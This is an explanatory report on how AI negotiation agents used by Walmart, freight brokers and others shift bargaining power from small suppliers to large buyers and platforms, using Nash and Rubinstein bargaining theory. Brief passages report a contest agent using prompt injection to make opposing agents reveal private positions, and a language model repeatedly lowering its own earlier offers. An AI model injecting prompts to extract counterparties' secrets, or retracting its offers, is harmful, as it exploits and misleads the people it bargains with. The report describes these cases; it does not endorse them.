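# How AI Negotiation Agents Shift Bargaining Power Between Platforms and Small Suppliers

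## Platforms, small suppliers and how a bargain is divided

A negotiation agent is software that makes, answers and accepts offers for a person or company, within limits they have set. Large companies now use such agents to bargain with their suppliers over prices, delivery dates and payment terms (how many days after delivery the buyer may wait before paying). Some of these companies are platforms. A platform, such as Amazon, Booking.com or Uber, connects many suppliers with customers and sets the terms on which they trade. Small suppliers are small businesses and self-employed people who sell to or through a much larger company, and their earnings depend heavily on the terms it grants. Economists developed a theory of how two parties might divide the gain from a deal long before negotiation software existed, and it is a good starting point for asking what automation might change.

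### Sellers and vendors

A small firm can do business with Amazon in two ways. It can sell to the public through the platform as a marketplace seller and pay the platform's fees, or it can sell its goods to Amazon as a wholesale vendor, and Amazon resells them.

In its 2023 complaint against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) distinguishes vendors from marketplace sellers, in a passage that appears in HackerNoon's *Distinguishing Online Marketplaces from Vendor Selling*. A vendor typically sells in batches and usually gives up control of the price that shoppers see. A marketplace seller keeps legal title to the goods, sells them one at a time and sets the price itself. In its reply to the FTC, Amazon also distinguishes the products it sells itself from those of other businesses, which it says set their prices independently. Regulators dispute how freely sellers can set prices under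 a parity clause, which stops a supplier from selling more cheaply elsewhere than on the platform.

Amazon (2026) reported that marketplace sellers accounted for 61% of the units its customers bought worldwide in the second quarter of 2026. Its revenue from services to these sellers, mainly commissions, fulfilment and shipping, was $46.8 billion that quarter. Advertising brought in another $19.8 billion, part of it from sellers and vendors who pay to appear near the top of search results.

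Most marketplace sellers cannot bargain because they face posted terms, which a company offers identically to everyone and each supplier can only accept or refuse. The California Attorney General's *Complaint of the People of the State of California* (2022), an antitrust suit against Amazon, states that one standard contract, the Business Solutions Agreement, binds every seller on the marketplace. A vendor, by contrast, agrees on a wholesale price with a particular buyer, so it has some room to negotiate, though it may have little leverage.

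If the California Attorney General is right, neither marketplace sellers nor wholesale suppliers can easily leave Amazon. The state's complaint cites a 2018 survey in which almost half of Amazon's marketplace sellers made 81% to 100% of their online revenue there. A consumer electronics brand that sells wholesale to Amazon told the state's lawyers that about three quarters of its US online device sales were on Amazon. The state chose these figures to show dependence, and the survey is old, but they make it plausible that many suppliers would lose a great deal if the relationship ended.

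### Why so much of the evidence comes from Walmart

Negotiation agents can be used where a company buys from suppliers. According to Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026), the company buys merchandise from suppliers to sell in its stores, clubs and online, and its net sales were $706.4 billion in the year to January 2026. Walmart is primarily a retailer, though it also runs an online marketplace and offers memberships, advertising and financial services.

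Walmart also had a practical reason to automate. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that the company had more than 100,000 suppliers and that around 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring more buyers to negotiate with these firms would have cost more than the extra value those buyers brought in, so Walmart gave the job to a chatbot.

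Other field cases are similar. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes Maersk using AI to negotiate freight services, Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom using it for maintenance and operations contracts, and Henkel using it for products with volatile prices. All four are large companies managing their own contracts, not marketplaces setting fees. Not all of their suppliers are small, since a contractor that maintains a telephone network may be quite big. Findings from such companies apply fairly directly to Amazon's wholesale vendors, but only by analogy to its marketplace sellers, because a seller on posted terms would first need Amazon to open a negotiation.

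### Dividing the gain from one lamp

Suppose a lamp costs a workshop 60 to make and is worth 100 to a platform that would resell it. The surplus, the total gain from a deal, is 40. Any price between 60 and 100 would split the surplus between them, but these figures alone don't show which split is more likely.

Each side's outside option, which is what it would earn without the deal, narrows the range of prices both would accept. Say the maker could earn 10 by selling the lamp elsewhere, and the platform could earn 25 by stocking a rival lamp. The maker will then refuse any price below 70, because it needs to cover its cost of 60 and the 10 it could earn elsewhere. The platform will refuse any price above 75, because it would then earn less than 25. These limits are their reservation prices, the worst price at which each would still agree. Outside options account for 35 of the surplus of 40,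 so the two sides are bargaining over the remaining 5.

The standard way to divide that remainder goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, imagined two highly rational people, equal in bargaining skill, each fully aware of what the other wants. He asked what agreement they would reach and imposed three conditions on the answer:

- The parties never settle on a deal if another would leave both better off.
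- If the parties would choose a certain deal from a wide set of possibilities, they still choose it when some of the others disappear.
- If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.

The only outcome that satisfies all three is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, with each gain measured from what that side would get without agreement. For the lamp, a price of 72.5 leaves each side 2.5 better off than its outside option, so the product is 6.25. At 71.5 the gains are 1.5 and 3.5, and the product falls to 5.25. Nash showed that when money can change hands freely, both sides gain the same amount of money compared with having no deal.

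Equal skill is a strong thing to assume about a workshop and a platform. Later economists relaxed it by adding a bargaining weight: the supplier's share, from 0 to 1, of the gain left after both outside options are covered. The rule then reads:

**supplier's profit = its outside option + weight × (surplus − both outside options)**

With a weight of 0.5, the maker earns 10 + 0.5 × (40 − 10 − 25) = 12.5, and with a weight of 0.3, it earns 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 11.5.

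| Maker's weight | Price | Maker's profit | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 28.5 |
| 0.5 | 72.5 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| 1 | 75 | 15 | 25 |

The drop from 0.5 to 0.3 lowers the price by only about 1.4%, but it lowers the maker's profit by 8%. A buyer that measures its success by the percentage taken off the price can therefore report a modest saving that is a serious loss to the maker.

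The same drop could have another cause. Suppose the weight stays at 0.5 but the rival lamp improves, so that the platform could earn 27 without the deal. Only 3 remains to divide, and the maker again earns 11.5. When a supplier's margin shrinks after a buyer introduces an agent, the cause could therefore be harder bargaining by the agent or better alternatives for the buyer that year.

For a marketplace seller, the calculation applies to the fee instead of the price. If the lamp sells to the public at 100 and the platform has no costs of its own, a fee of 27.5 leaves the maker with the same amount as a wholesale price of 72.5.

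The surplus can also grow beyond 40. In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack barter without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and both gain because each wants the other's things more than his own. Payment terms allow a similar trade. If being paid a month sooner is worth 2 to the maker, and paying sooner costs the platform only 0.5, the change adds 1.5 to the surplus, and with a weight of 0.5 the maker gets half of that. An agent that finds such trades could leave a supplier better off even while it bargains hard on price.

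### Patience and the cost of another round

Nash's conditions describe the agreement but not the haggling that leads to it. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models the haggling as a game in which two players take turns proposing how to split a pie of size 1. After each proposal, the other player either accepts, which ends the game, or refuses and makes the next proposal.

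Suppose delay costs something: a share that the maker gets one round later is worth only a fraction *m* of the same share today, and for the platform the fraction is *p*. Let the maker keep *x* whenever it proposes, and the platform keep *y* whenever it proposes. The maker has to offer the platform only as much as the platform would gain by refusing and proposing in the next round, so 1 − *x* = *p* × *y*. The same reasoning in reverse gives 1 − *y* = *m* × *x*. Solving the two equations,

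*x* = (1 − *p*) / (1 − *m* × *p*).

If both fractions are 0.9, the side that proposes first keeps about 53% of the pie. If the platform's fraction rises to 0.95, so that waiting bothers it less, the maker's share drops to about 34% even though it still goes first. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives the general result that "it always pays to be more patient."

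When the gap between offers becomes very short, going first no longer helps, and the maker's share settles at the platform's discount rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates. A discount rate is the speed at which a gain loses value to someone waiting for it. If the platform's rate is 9% a year and the workshop's is 21%, because it has wages to pay and expensive credit, the workshop's share is 9/(9 + 21), or 0.3. This is one possible explanation for the lower weight in the lamp example, even if nobody at the workshop negotiates badly.

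A second version of the model bears more directly on software. The amount to be divided keeps its value, but each side pays a fixed cost for every round that passes without agreement. The side with the lower cost then takes everything, or nearly everything. In the lamp example, where 5 is left to divide, suppose another round costs the maker 1 in lost working time and costs the platform's agent 0.1. If the platform makes the first offer, it keeps the whole 5. If the maker goes first, it keeps only 0.1. The two sides agree at once in either case, so neither pays for a second round. The maker gives way because another round would cost it more than it would cost the platform.

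The result depends on each side knowing the other's costs exactly and reasoning flawlessly through a chain of hypothetical offers, so it is not a forecast. It is also fragile, since with exactly equal costs the model allows many outcomes, some involving delay. Still, another round of bargaining costs a large buyer's agent almost nothing, while the owner of a workshop has to stop making lamps. The model gives a clear reason why that difference could matter even when the agent is no cleverer than the owner.

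Binmore and colleagues point out that in models where only one side makes offers, that side has all the bargaining power. It does not need to be patient. In the lamp example, this means a weight of 0 and a price of 70. Posted terms come close to this, but a company that offers every supplier the same terms cannot push each one down to its own reservation price.

### When an outside option counts

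The weighted rule has a weakness in how it treats outside options. *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989) compares two predictions. The first, which is standard in economic models, treats outside options as the payoffs from disagreement, as the lamp calculation does. The second comes from a step-by-step model of offers and refusals, in which an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would really leave to take it. In the experiment, the second prediction performed well compared with the first.

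The two rules divide the lamp's surplus of 40 differently. The weighted rule gave the maker 12.5. The other rule starts with an equal split, 20 each, ignoring the outside options. The maker's alternative of 10 is worse than 20, so its threat to use it isn't credible. The platform's alternative of 25 is better than 20, so the platform has to get 25 and the maker keeps the other 15.

The gap matters because one of the main worries about platforms is that they gain by making suppliers' alternatives worse. Under the weighted rule, cutting the maker's outside option from 10 to 6 lowers its profit from 12.5 to 10.5. In the step-by-step model, the same cut does not change its profit, because the maker would not have left for 10 anyway.

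Which account fits better depends on what pushes the two sides to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, studied two motives, impatience and the risk that talks break down, and found that with either one the result of alternating offers approaches Nash's solution as the motive becomes very weak. The motives differ in where the gains are measured from. If talks can collapse for reasons outside either side's control, leaving each with its alternative, the gains are measured from those alternatives, as in the lamp calculation. If the only pressure is impatience, the alternatives matter only when one side would actually walk out. Real negotiations surely involve some of both, so the weighted rule is best treated as a rough guide, more reliable on the direction in which a change moves the price than on how far.

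### What automation could change

Every quantity in the lamp example could change once software does the bargaining. An agent may cut the cost of another round, bargain more skilfully than the person it replaces, or find trades that enlarge the surplus. The company that runs it may also know more about its suppliers' reservation prices than they know about its own. Suppliers can in principle buy agents too, but *The Power of AI to Shape Negotiations*, an article in the business school INSEAD's magazine, INSEAD Knowledge, warns that powerful clients could impose their choice of agent on smaller counterparts.

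Do platforms and other large buyers gain more from automated negotiation than their small suppliers do? If so, can agents working for the suppliers win back the difference, either one firm at a time or by building countervailing power, the strength that the weaker side of a market gains by organising against the stronger?

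## How automated negotiators work and which suppliers they reach

Before an agent can bargain, the buying company has to decide what the agent should ask for and how much it may give up. The bargaining itself is mostly arithmetic. The working examples come from procurement at large companies and from freight brokers who hire trucking firms, and one set of results comes from simulation. None of this evidence comes from a marketplace negotiating its fees with sellers.

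### Setting the targets and limits

Pactum, a software company with offices in California and Estonia, makes the chatbot that Walmart uses. *This A.I. startup is saving Walmart and other big companies millions* (Kahn, 2021) describes how it works. Pactum's negotiation experts ask the client what it wants on price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees, which trade-offs it would accept, and which limits it will never cross. The chatbot then asks the supplier questions to learn its preferences. It looks for the deal worth most to the client while trying to leave the supplier reasonably satisfied.

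In its first trial, Walmart mainly wanted to pay suppliers later or get a discount for paying early. In exchange, according to Van Hoek and colleagues, the chatbot could offer 30, 60 or 90 days' written notice of termination instead of Walmart's existing right to end the contract immediately and without a reason. It could also offer some suppliers the chance to sell more to Walmart.

To compare such packages, an agent needs a single score for each. In *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, Faratin, Sierra and Jennings proposed rating each issue from 0 to 1, multiplying each rating by a weight for its importance, and adding up the results. Suppose a buyer gives price a weight of 0.6 and payment terms a weight of 0.4. The price rating rises evenly from 0 for no discount to 1 for a 4% discount, and the payment rating rises evenly from 0 at 15 days to 1 at 60 days. A 1% discount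 with payment after 60 days scores 0.55, slightly less than the 0.58 for a 3% discount with payment after 30 days.

The buyer hardly cares whether it gets a bigger discount or another 30 days to pay, so its agent can offer both and let the supplier choose. A supplier that borrows at 10% a year should take the smaller discount and the later payment, because waiting another 30 days costs it about 0.8% of the invoice, while the bigger discount would cost it 2%. This kind of trade can enlarge the surplus, and an agent can look for it with every supplier it talks to.

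### How the agent chooses each offer

Once the limits are in place, the agent needs a rule for moving between them. Faratin and his colleagues published a widely used one in 1998, for software that would arrange services inside British Telecom. It makes the offer depend on how much time has passed:

**offer in round *t* = floor + (*t* / *T*)^(1/β) × (ceiling − floor)**

Here *T* is the number of rounds and β sets the shape of the curve. An agent with β below 1, called Boulware, barely changes its offer until the deadline is close, while an agent with β above 1, called a Conceder, makes most of its concessions early. A seller's agent uses the same curve in the opposite direction, starting high and coming down.

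Take a freight broker that opens at $2,000 for a load, may go up to $2,400 and has four rounds to raise its offer.

| Round | Tough agent (β = 0.5, exponent 2) | Soft agent (β = 2, exponent 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 2,025 | 2,200 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 2,283 |
| 3 | 2,225 | 2,346 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 2,400 |

The agent also decides mechanically when to accept. Each time the trucking firm names a rate, the agent calculates its next offer and accepts if the firm's rate is at least as good for the broker. A trucker who starts at 2,450 and comes down by 80 each time would accept the tough agent's offer of 2,225 in the third round, because the trucker's own next request would have been 2,210. Against the soft agent, the same trucker gets down to 2,290, and the agent accepts because its next offer would have been 2,346. The broker pays 65 less with the tough agent.

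The tough agent can also lose the load. A trucker who needs at least 2,250 and hangs up after the third round's offer would accept the soft agent's 2,283 but not the tough agent's offer, which reaches only 2,225 by then.

*Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) measured this trade-off in 21,000 simulated freight negotiations per strategy. The tougher agent, with a β of 0.6, reached agreement 66.0% of the time and kept 72% of the price range when it did. An agent with a β of 2 reached agreement 72.3% of the time and kept 64%. Wang and Bras work for a freight company, but all the loads were synthetic and the truckers were five scripted characters, such as a hardliner who barely moves. The broker's offers rose only to a target in the middle of the range, so any deal saved at least half the range unless the target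 rose during the talks. This makes the comparison between strategies more informative than the size of the savings.

Faratin and colleagues also proposed rules that do not depend on time. One copies the other side's concessions. Another slows the agent's concessions as more firms compete for the same work. In its simplest version, the agent gives up a share of its range equal to e^(−*n*), where *n* is the number of firms it is talking to. The broker would offer 2,147 to a lone trucker, 2,054 to each of two truckers and 2,003 to each of five. Because the formula includes the buyer's outside option, an agent that can negotiate with many firms at once has a reason to concede less to each.

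### Tougher where there is more to divide

Nguyen and colleagues replaced the fixed β with one the agent calculates for each load, equal to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the floor and the target. If the broker's range is 2,000 to 2,020, the gap is 1% and β is 3, so the first raise covers 63% of the range. If the range is 2,000 to 2,400 and the broker has no separate target, the gap is 20% and β falls to 0.15. The four offers are then 2,000, 2,004, 2,059 and 2,400.

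A trucker cannot see the range, so the two loads look the same to them. The rule concedes quickly when the broker has little to gain by holding out and resists conceding when it has a lot to gain. In the simulations, it kept 62% of the range on loads with a narrow range and 76% on loads with a wide one, where it also reached fewer agreements. The design makes commercial sense for a broker that wants to keep its trucks moving, but it means suppliers face the hardest bargaining on the deals with the most surplus.

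"Anchor-and-resume" in the title refers to how the software handles a target that changes during the talks, for example because diesel prices jump. Suppose the soft agent has already offered 2,283 when the target drops from 2,400 to 2,300. If it switched straight to the new curve, its next offer would be 2,260, which the trucker would reasonably take as bad faith. Instead, the software finds the point on the new curve that matches or just exceeds its last offer and continues from there, so it offers 2,300. If the new target were below 2,283, it would repeat 2,283. The broker never takes back an offer, but in the simulations only 30% of the talks in which it had to hold its offer this way ended in a deal.

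### What the language model does, and when a person steps in

In this design, a formula sets the prices and a language model only puts them into sentences. Nguyen and colleagues also let a small open-weight model, GPT-OSS 20B, set the prices itself. It reached agreement about as often as the formula did, but kept 64% of the price range, compared with 69% for the formula. It also lowered its own earlier offers an average of 2.6 times per negotiation, which its instructions had not forbidden. Larger models may well do better.

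Keeping the model away from prices also protects the buyer from prompt injection, in which someone writes a message that gets a model to follow their instructions instead of its owner's. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reports that one entry in an MIT negotiation contest used prompt injection to get opposing agents to reveal their private positions.

This protection also has a drawback for the supplier. The pricing formula uses only the number in a trucker's message, so a good argument about a long detour or a heavy load has no effect. An agent with this design therefore needs some way to pass unusual cases to a person.

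Companies involve people at different points in the negotiation. According to Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*, anything outside the client's limits goes to the client's staff. According to Revilla and Saenz, a human expert approves the final deal at Maersk, while Walmart lets AI negotiate the restocking of some frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval.

### When haggling pays

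Buyers have usually chosen not to negotiate with small suppliers, because negotiating is worthwhile only if the expected percentage saving, multiplied by the value of the contract, exceeds the cost of negotiating. If the buyer's time and the paperwork cost $2,000 and the usual saving is 3%, the contract must be worth more than about $66,700. If an AI agent cuts that cost to $20, the threshold drops to about $670, and negotiating becomes worthwhile with thousands of suppliers that buyers had previously left alone.

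| Cost of one negotiation | Smallest contract worth haggling over, at a 3% saving |
|---|---|
| $6,500 | $216,700 |
| $2,000 | $66,700 |
| $600 | $20,000 |
| $20 | $670 |

Failed talks also raise the contract value needed to break even. If only 68% of talks end in a deal and a human buyer costs $2,000 per attempt, the contract must be worth about $98,000.

The $20 is an illustration, and early prices were much higher. Kahn reports that in 2021 Pactum charged $120,000 a year plus $600 to $6,500 for each successful negotiation. On those terms a client still had little reason to pursue a $5,000 contract. But Pactum also sold a three-year licence at $120,000 a year plus a quarter of the first year's gains, with the licence fee deducted from that quarter. Under this plan a client that saves 3% covers the fee once it has negotiated $4 million of purchases. After that, adding another supplier costs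 the client at most a share of whatever that supplier gives up, so almost no contract is too small to be worth negotiating.

A low spending threshold selects suppliers by how much the buyer spends with them, not by their size. Procurement staff call those with whom the buyer spends little "tail" suppliers. A large manufacturer can be in Walmart's tail if it sells Walmart only a few ovens, but a workshop with total sales of $50,000 would always be in the tail if it sold to Walmart.

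### The Walmart pilot

Walmart's Canadian business ran a three-month pilot from January 2021. It covered goods not for resale, such as shopping carts and fleet services, and Walmart's buyers picked suppliers whose payment terms and prices seemed like they could be improved. The company invited about 100 of them and 89 took part.

Van Hoek and colleagues report that the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the 89 suppliers (about 57) in an average of 11 days. Walmart had calculated that a 20% agreement rate would be enough to cover its costs. Walmart saved an average of 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. After improving the scripts and extending the system to the United States, Chile and South Africa, it reached deals with 68% of the suppliers it approached and saved 3%.

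These are the buyer's own figures, and Michael DeWitt, one of the four authors, led the project at Walmart. Savings might have doubled because the scripts improved, but the countries and suppliers also changed, so the increase isn't clear evidence that the chatbot learned to bargain harder.

The pilot also extended Walmart's payment terms "to an average of 35 days", according to the original article, and Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023) quotes the same words. ProcureCon Supply Chain, a conference organiser, instead describes an average extension of 35 days. The original wording gives only the resulting average, so the length of the extension is unknown.

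Mistaking the 35-day payment term for a 35-day extension overstates what suppliers gave up. At 10% annual interest, 35 extra days would cost a supplier about 1% of the invoice. The original article's example of a trade-off is a move from 10 days to between 15 and 60. If suppliers moved from 10 days to 35, the delay cost them about 0.7%, and if they moved from 30 days, it cost them 0.1%. Including the discount, the average supplier probably gave up between 1.6% and 2.2% of the contract's value, not the 2.5% that the misreading implies.

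Even so, a supplier earning a 10% margin on a $100,000 contract would lose $1,500 of its $10,000 profit to the discount. Suppose Walmart has a one in ten chance of dropping the supplier each year, and must now give it 90 days' notice. If that protects only the supplier's profit, the notice is worth about $250 a year. If another 40% of the supplier's revenue pays for staff and rent that it can't cut quickly, the notice is worth about $1,200 a year and nearly covers the discount. Extra orders could cover the rest. A deal like this could plausibly leave a supplier better off, but only if Walmart's promises are worth more to it than the discount.

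### Other companies that use Pactum

Pactum's *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous* lists more than 50 large clients, including Honeywell, the supermarket group Ahold Delhaize USA, Linde, Otto Group and Coupang, and gives typical cost cuts of 1% to 7%. Otto and Coupang both run online marketplaces, but Pactum's published results cover its clients' own purchasing. Pactum is a vendor, so it has an incentive to publish its best cases.

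Pactum's figures still show what the software does at scale. They cover more than 50,000 negotiations in campaigns, each of which pursues one goal with many suppliers at once. Of the suppliers contacted, 63% began to negotiate, and one agreement in four came within a day of the first email. The campaigns won more than $21 million in discounts, including discounts for early payment. That is about $420 per negotiation, so either the contracts were very small or, more likely, many campaigns sought later payment instead. Where payment terms improved for the buyer, the median change was 30 more days to pay.

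Pactum reports more than 2,500 negotiations at Honeywell, covering nearly $500 million of spending. The average is about $200,000 each, well above the level at which a human negotiation costing $2,000 would pay for itself. Some suppliers that agents reach were large enough for a person to bargain with, but lower on a busy buyer's list of priorities.

### Freight brokers and small trucking firms

Freight brokers take orders from companies with goods to move, hire trucking firms to carry them, and keep the difference between what the companies pay and what the truckers charge. This makes them more like platforms than Walmart's purchasing department is. Many of the truckers are owner-operators, who drive their own vehicles. Brokers and truckers negotiate over individual loads, often by phone, and several software companies now sell voice agents that negotiate for the broker.

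HappyRobot's *200,000 Calls. Zero Extra Headcount* describes one such agent at the brokerage Circle Logistics. The agent presents loads to truckers, negotiates rates, confirms bookings, checks for fraud and sends data from each call to Circle's systems. Staff used to spend much of the day on these calls. HappyRobot doesn't report how much the truckers earned before or after the change.

In FreightWaves' *The Journey to the Touchless Load*, the rival vendor Vooma estimates that brokers answer perhaps 40% of truckers' calls. Its client Whitewater Freight had ten people handling 2,900 calls a week, half of them from truckers who did not qualify for the work. Whitewater now books 86% of the loads it posts, without having hired anyone. Another vendor, Numeo, describes a 2025 demonstration in which the company Lanesurf contacted 96 trucking firms at once and booked a load in under ten minutes.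 FleetWorks' product serves the same need, and FreightWaves' *Fleetworks’ AI-powered carrier rep stands out from the pack* recommends it to brokers as a way to pay less to move a load.

Truckers are starting to get their own agents. Overdrive's *Hey Bubba, why hasn't AI taken over trucking?* (2026) describes one that phones several brokers at once and keeps to the driver's minimum price, though few drivers have adopted it.

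### Do neglected suppliers gain a voice or lose their slack?

Martin Rand, Pactum's co-founder, told Kahn that some suppliers feel more "heard" by the chatbot than they ever did by the client's staff. The opposite view is that being ignored was comfortable, because a supplier that nobody chased kept its old price and 30-day payment terms for years. Clients now use the agent to renegotiate both.

An AI agent can lower freight rates by letting a broker negotiate with more truckers, which also leaves the winning trucker a smaller gain. Suppose ten truckers call about a load, the lowest rates they would accept are spread at random between 2,000 and 2,400, and the broker plays them off against each other until only the cheapest is left. If the broker has time for four calls, the rate averages 2,160 and the winner would have accepted 2,080 on average, a gain of 80. If an agent answers all ten,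 the rate averages 2,073 and the winner would have accepted 2,036, a gain of about 36.

The broker pays 87 less. Half of that is a real saving, because a better-placed truck now gets the job, and the other half comes from lower trucker earnings. If the same four truckers always used to get through, each made an average of 20 per load and now makes about 4, while the other six went from nothing to about 4. Those six can now negotiate, but truckers as a group earn less than half of what they did.

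Longer payment terms may be worse for suppliers than price cuts, because they can shrink the total surplus as well as shift it to the buyer. If a supplier borrows at 10% and the buyer at 5%, paying a $100,000 invoice 30 days later costs the supplier $822 and saves the buyer $411. The $411 difference goes to the supplier's bank. Pactum says that ten more days on $1 billion of purchases frees about $27 million for the buyer. That cash has to come from suppliers. Pactum's newer option of early payment through the buyer's own finance programme could reduce the loss, depending on what the programme charges.

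The evidence that suppliers are happy with automated negotiation is limited. Van Hoek and colleagues found that 83% of the suppliers they interviewed called the Walmart system easy to use, and many liked being able to answer at their own pace and make a counteroffer. But the interviews covered only suppliers that had reached a deal. Even if all 57 of them took part, only about 47 of the 100 suppliers that Walmart invited called the system easy to use. Several of those interviewed would have preferred to meet in person, and others disliked a script that stopped them from going back to an earlier step.

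According to Pactum, 82% of Walmart's suppliers preferred the software to a human, which is a much stronger claim than that they found it easy to use. Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, citing Bloomberg, puts the share at about 75%. However, a teaching case from the business school Thunderbird notes trouble in maintaining relationships with suppliers. Suppliers can also like a chatbot and still get a worse deal from it, so experiments with human suppliers are useful.

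A better argument for the optimists is that suppliers can refuse. If a firm can keep its old terms, its agreement is good evidence that the new deal suits it, and about a third of the suppliers in the Walmart pilot did not agree. But a firm that fears losing the customer might accept a deal that leaves it worse off. Van Hoek and colleagues do not report what happened to the firms that did not agree, or whether the extra orders Walmart offered ever arrived.

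A supplier's refusal may also be less final than it was with a human buyer. Pactum advertises that a client can restart talks in one click with suppliers that declined or never replied, and can ask all its suppliers for a discount at the end of each quarter. Each new round takes far more effort from the owner of a small firm than from the client.

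## Why most marketplace sellers are offered fixed terms

Most marketplace sellers have nobody to negotiate with, whereas a trucker who dislikes a broker's rate can propose another. On November 5, Amazon told its US sellers what it would charge in 2027 for packing and shipping their orders (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon sellers face average $0.19 FBA fee rise from January 15, 2027*). The average charge will rise by $0.19 per unit, about 0.8% of the average selling price, which implies an average price of about $24. A seller who makes a 10% profit on a $24 item would lose about 8% of that profit. Sellers can raise their prices, use Amazon's warehouses less or leave, but they can't make a counteroffer.

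Posted fees can also fall. Next year, the charge for a 65-inch television box drops from $48.57 to $36.55, while the charge for a 97-inch bulletin board rises from $50.93 to $69.75. In Europe, Amazon cut its fees for 2026 by an average of €0.17 per unit. Two sellers of the same box pay the same fee, apart from temporary discounts that Amazon gives to eligible new sellers and products.

### What Amazon charges

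The commissions below come from Amazon's *Standard selling fees*, and the fulfilment charges come from Rijo. The price per click comes from *Amazon Is Expanding Its Monopoly* (Knox and Milani, 2026), a memo by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for independent businesses.

| Charge | Rate | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Selling plan | $0.99 per item, or $39.99 a month | Every seller |
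| Referral fee (commission) | Mostly 8% to 15% of the total price, usually at least $0.30 | Every seller |
| Closing fee | $1.80 per item | Sellers of media products |
| Fulfilment | $2.49 for a phone case under $10, rising to $2.72 in January 2027, plus a 3.5% surcharge | Sellers who have Amazon store and ship their goods |
| Storage | Varies, with a penalty for running short of stock | The same sellers |
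| Advertising | Auction, close to $1.20 per click | Sellers who want a paid place in search results |

A phone case that sells for $9 will cost its seller $1.35 in commission (15%) and about $2.82 in fulfilment from January. Together, these fees are 46% of the price, before storage or advertising.

Knox and Milani estimate that Amazon takes 47% of US marketplace sellers' sales across all products, up from 41% in 2022, and that it collected $151 billion from these sellers in 2025. The institute wants the government to break up Amazon, so it has a stake in a high figure, but other estimates are close. Marketplace Pulse's *The Paradoxical Dependence of Amazon & Its Sellers* estimates these sellers' sales at about $300 billion a year, which would make Amazon's share 50%. One seller told Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) that Amazon takes about $80 of a $150 sale.

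Amazon replies that only the selling plan and the referral fee are compulsory, and that referral fees average about 15% or less. Most sellers say they can't succeed without the optional services, according to Modern Retail. But much of the 47% pays for warehousing and delivery that a seller would otherwise have to buy elsewhere, so it isn't Amazon's share of the surplus.

The estimate and Mehta (2025) can also both be right, although they seem to conflict. In *Update to U.S. Referral and Fulfillment by Amazon fees for 2026*, Mehta, an Amazon vice president, wrote that fees would rise by only $0.08 per unit in 2026, after no increase in 2025. Knox and Milani find that commission and advertising together grew from 20% to 23% of sellers' revenue in three years. A seller who buys more advertising can give up a larger share of revenue even if no fee rate changes.

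### Ranking, payment and the contract

A seller's place in the search results matters as much as its commission, because shoppers rarely buy what they don't see. Amazon sells some of these places by auction, and Knox and Milani cite a study in which ads took up as much as 70% of the top results in 2024. An auction lets a platform charge sellers different amounts without negotiating with them. Sellers with more profit to gain from a click can bid more, so the platform collects more from successful sellers than it would from a uniform commission alone.

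In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so a seller who bids $1.50 for a click against a rival's $1.20 pays $1.20. Morton (2026), in *FTC, 22 States Say Amazon Secretly Charged $20B+ In Ad Auction Surcharges*, reports that regulators accuse Amazon of telling sellers it ran such auctions while adding hidden surcharges. If they are right, Amazon kept part of the difference between the two bids, which the winner should have saved.

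Amazon sets the other conditions in the same way. It now holds a seller's money for at least seven days after delivery. For a seller who borrows at 10%, each extra week of waiting costs about 0.2% of the sale, a quarter of next year's average fee rise. When Amazon changed its seller contract in 2026, it told sellers that continuing to use its services would count as acceptance.

*Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing* (Knox, 2026) describes a seller of bedsheet bands whom Amazon had removed two years earlier without fully explaining why. Soon after, a stranger on WeChat offered to get his account back for a price, using details that only an Amazon employee would know.

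### Haggling costs explain only part of it

The obvious explanation for fixed terms is that negotiating is expensive. Scott and Sattler, in *The Theory of List Price*, model a firm that sells at a list price and negotiates with some of the customers who find it too high. The firm stops negotiating if it costs too much. AI lowers that cost, so by this explanation platforms should soon start negotiating with sellers.

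Outside estimates of Amazon's business suggest this can't be the whole explanation. Marketplace Pulse counts about 500,000 active US sellers, of whom fewer than 8,000 make half the sales, though Amazon told Modern Retail that some of the firm's findings are inaccurate. If the $151 billion in fees that Knox and Milani estimate is split the same way, the other sellers pay Amazon an average of about $153,000 each a year. Negotiating a 3% change in that amount would be worth about $4,600, more than twice the $2,000 a human negotiation might cost. Most sellers surely pay far less than the average, but Amazon could have afforded to negotiate with many thousands of them before AI.

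### What a platform gains by refusing to haggle

*Optimal Selling Strategies* (Riley and Zeckhauser, 1983) offers another reason. In its model, a seller meets buyers one at a time without knowing how much each would pay, and can commit to a policy that the buyers know about. Here the platform is the seller, because it sells access to customers, and the workshops are its buyers.

Suppose lamps sell for 100. Low-cost workshops make them for 60 and high-cost workshops for 78. Both kinds could earn 10 elsewhere, so low-cost workshops would pay a fee of up to 30 and high-cost workshops up to 12. The two kinds are equally common. The platform has no costs and can't tell them apart.

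If the platform posts a fee of 30, only the low-cost workshops join, and it earns an average of 15 across all workshops. If it posts 12, every workshop joins and it earns 12 from each. Haggling also ends up earning 12 from each, because if the platform asks for 30 and then drops to 12 for any workshop that refuses, the low-cost workshops will learn to refuse too. It would average 21 only if they kept accepting 30.

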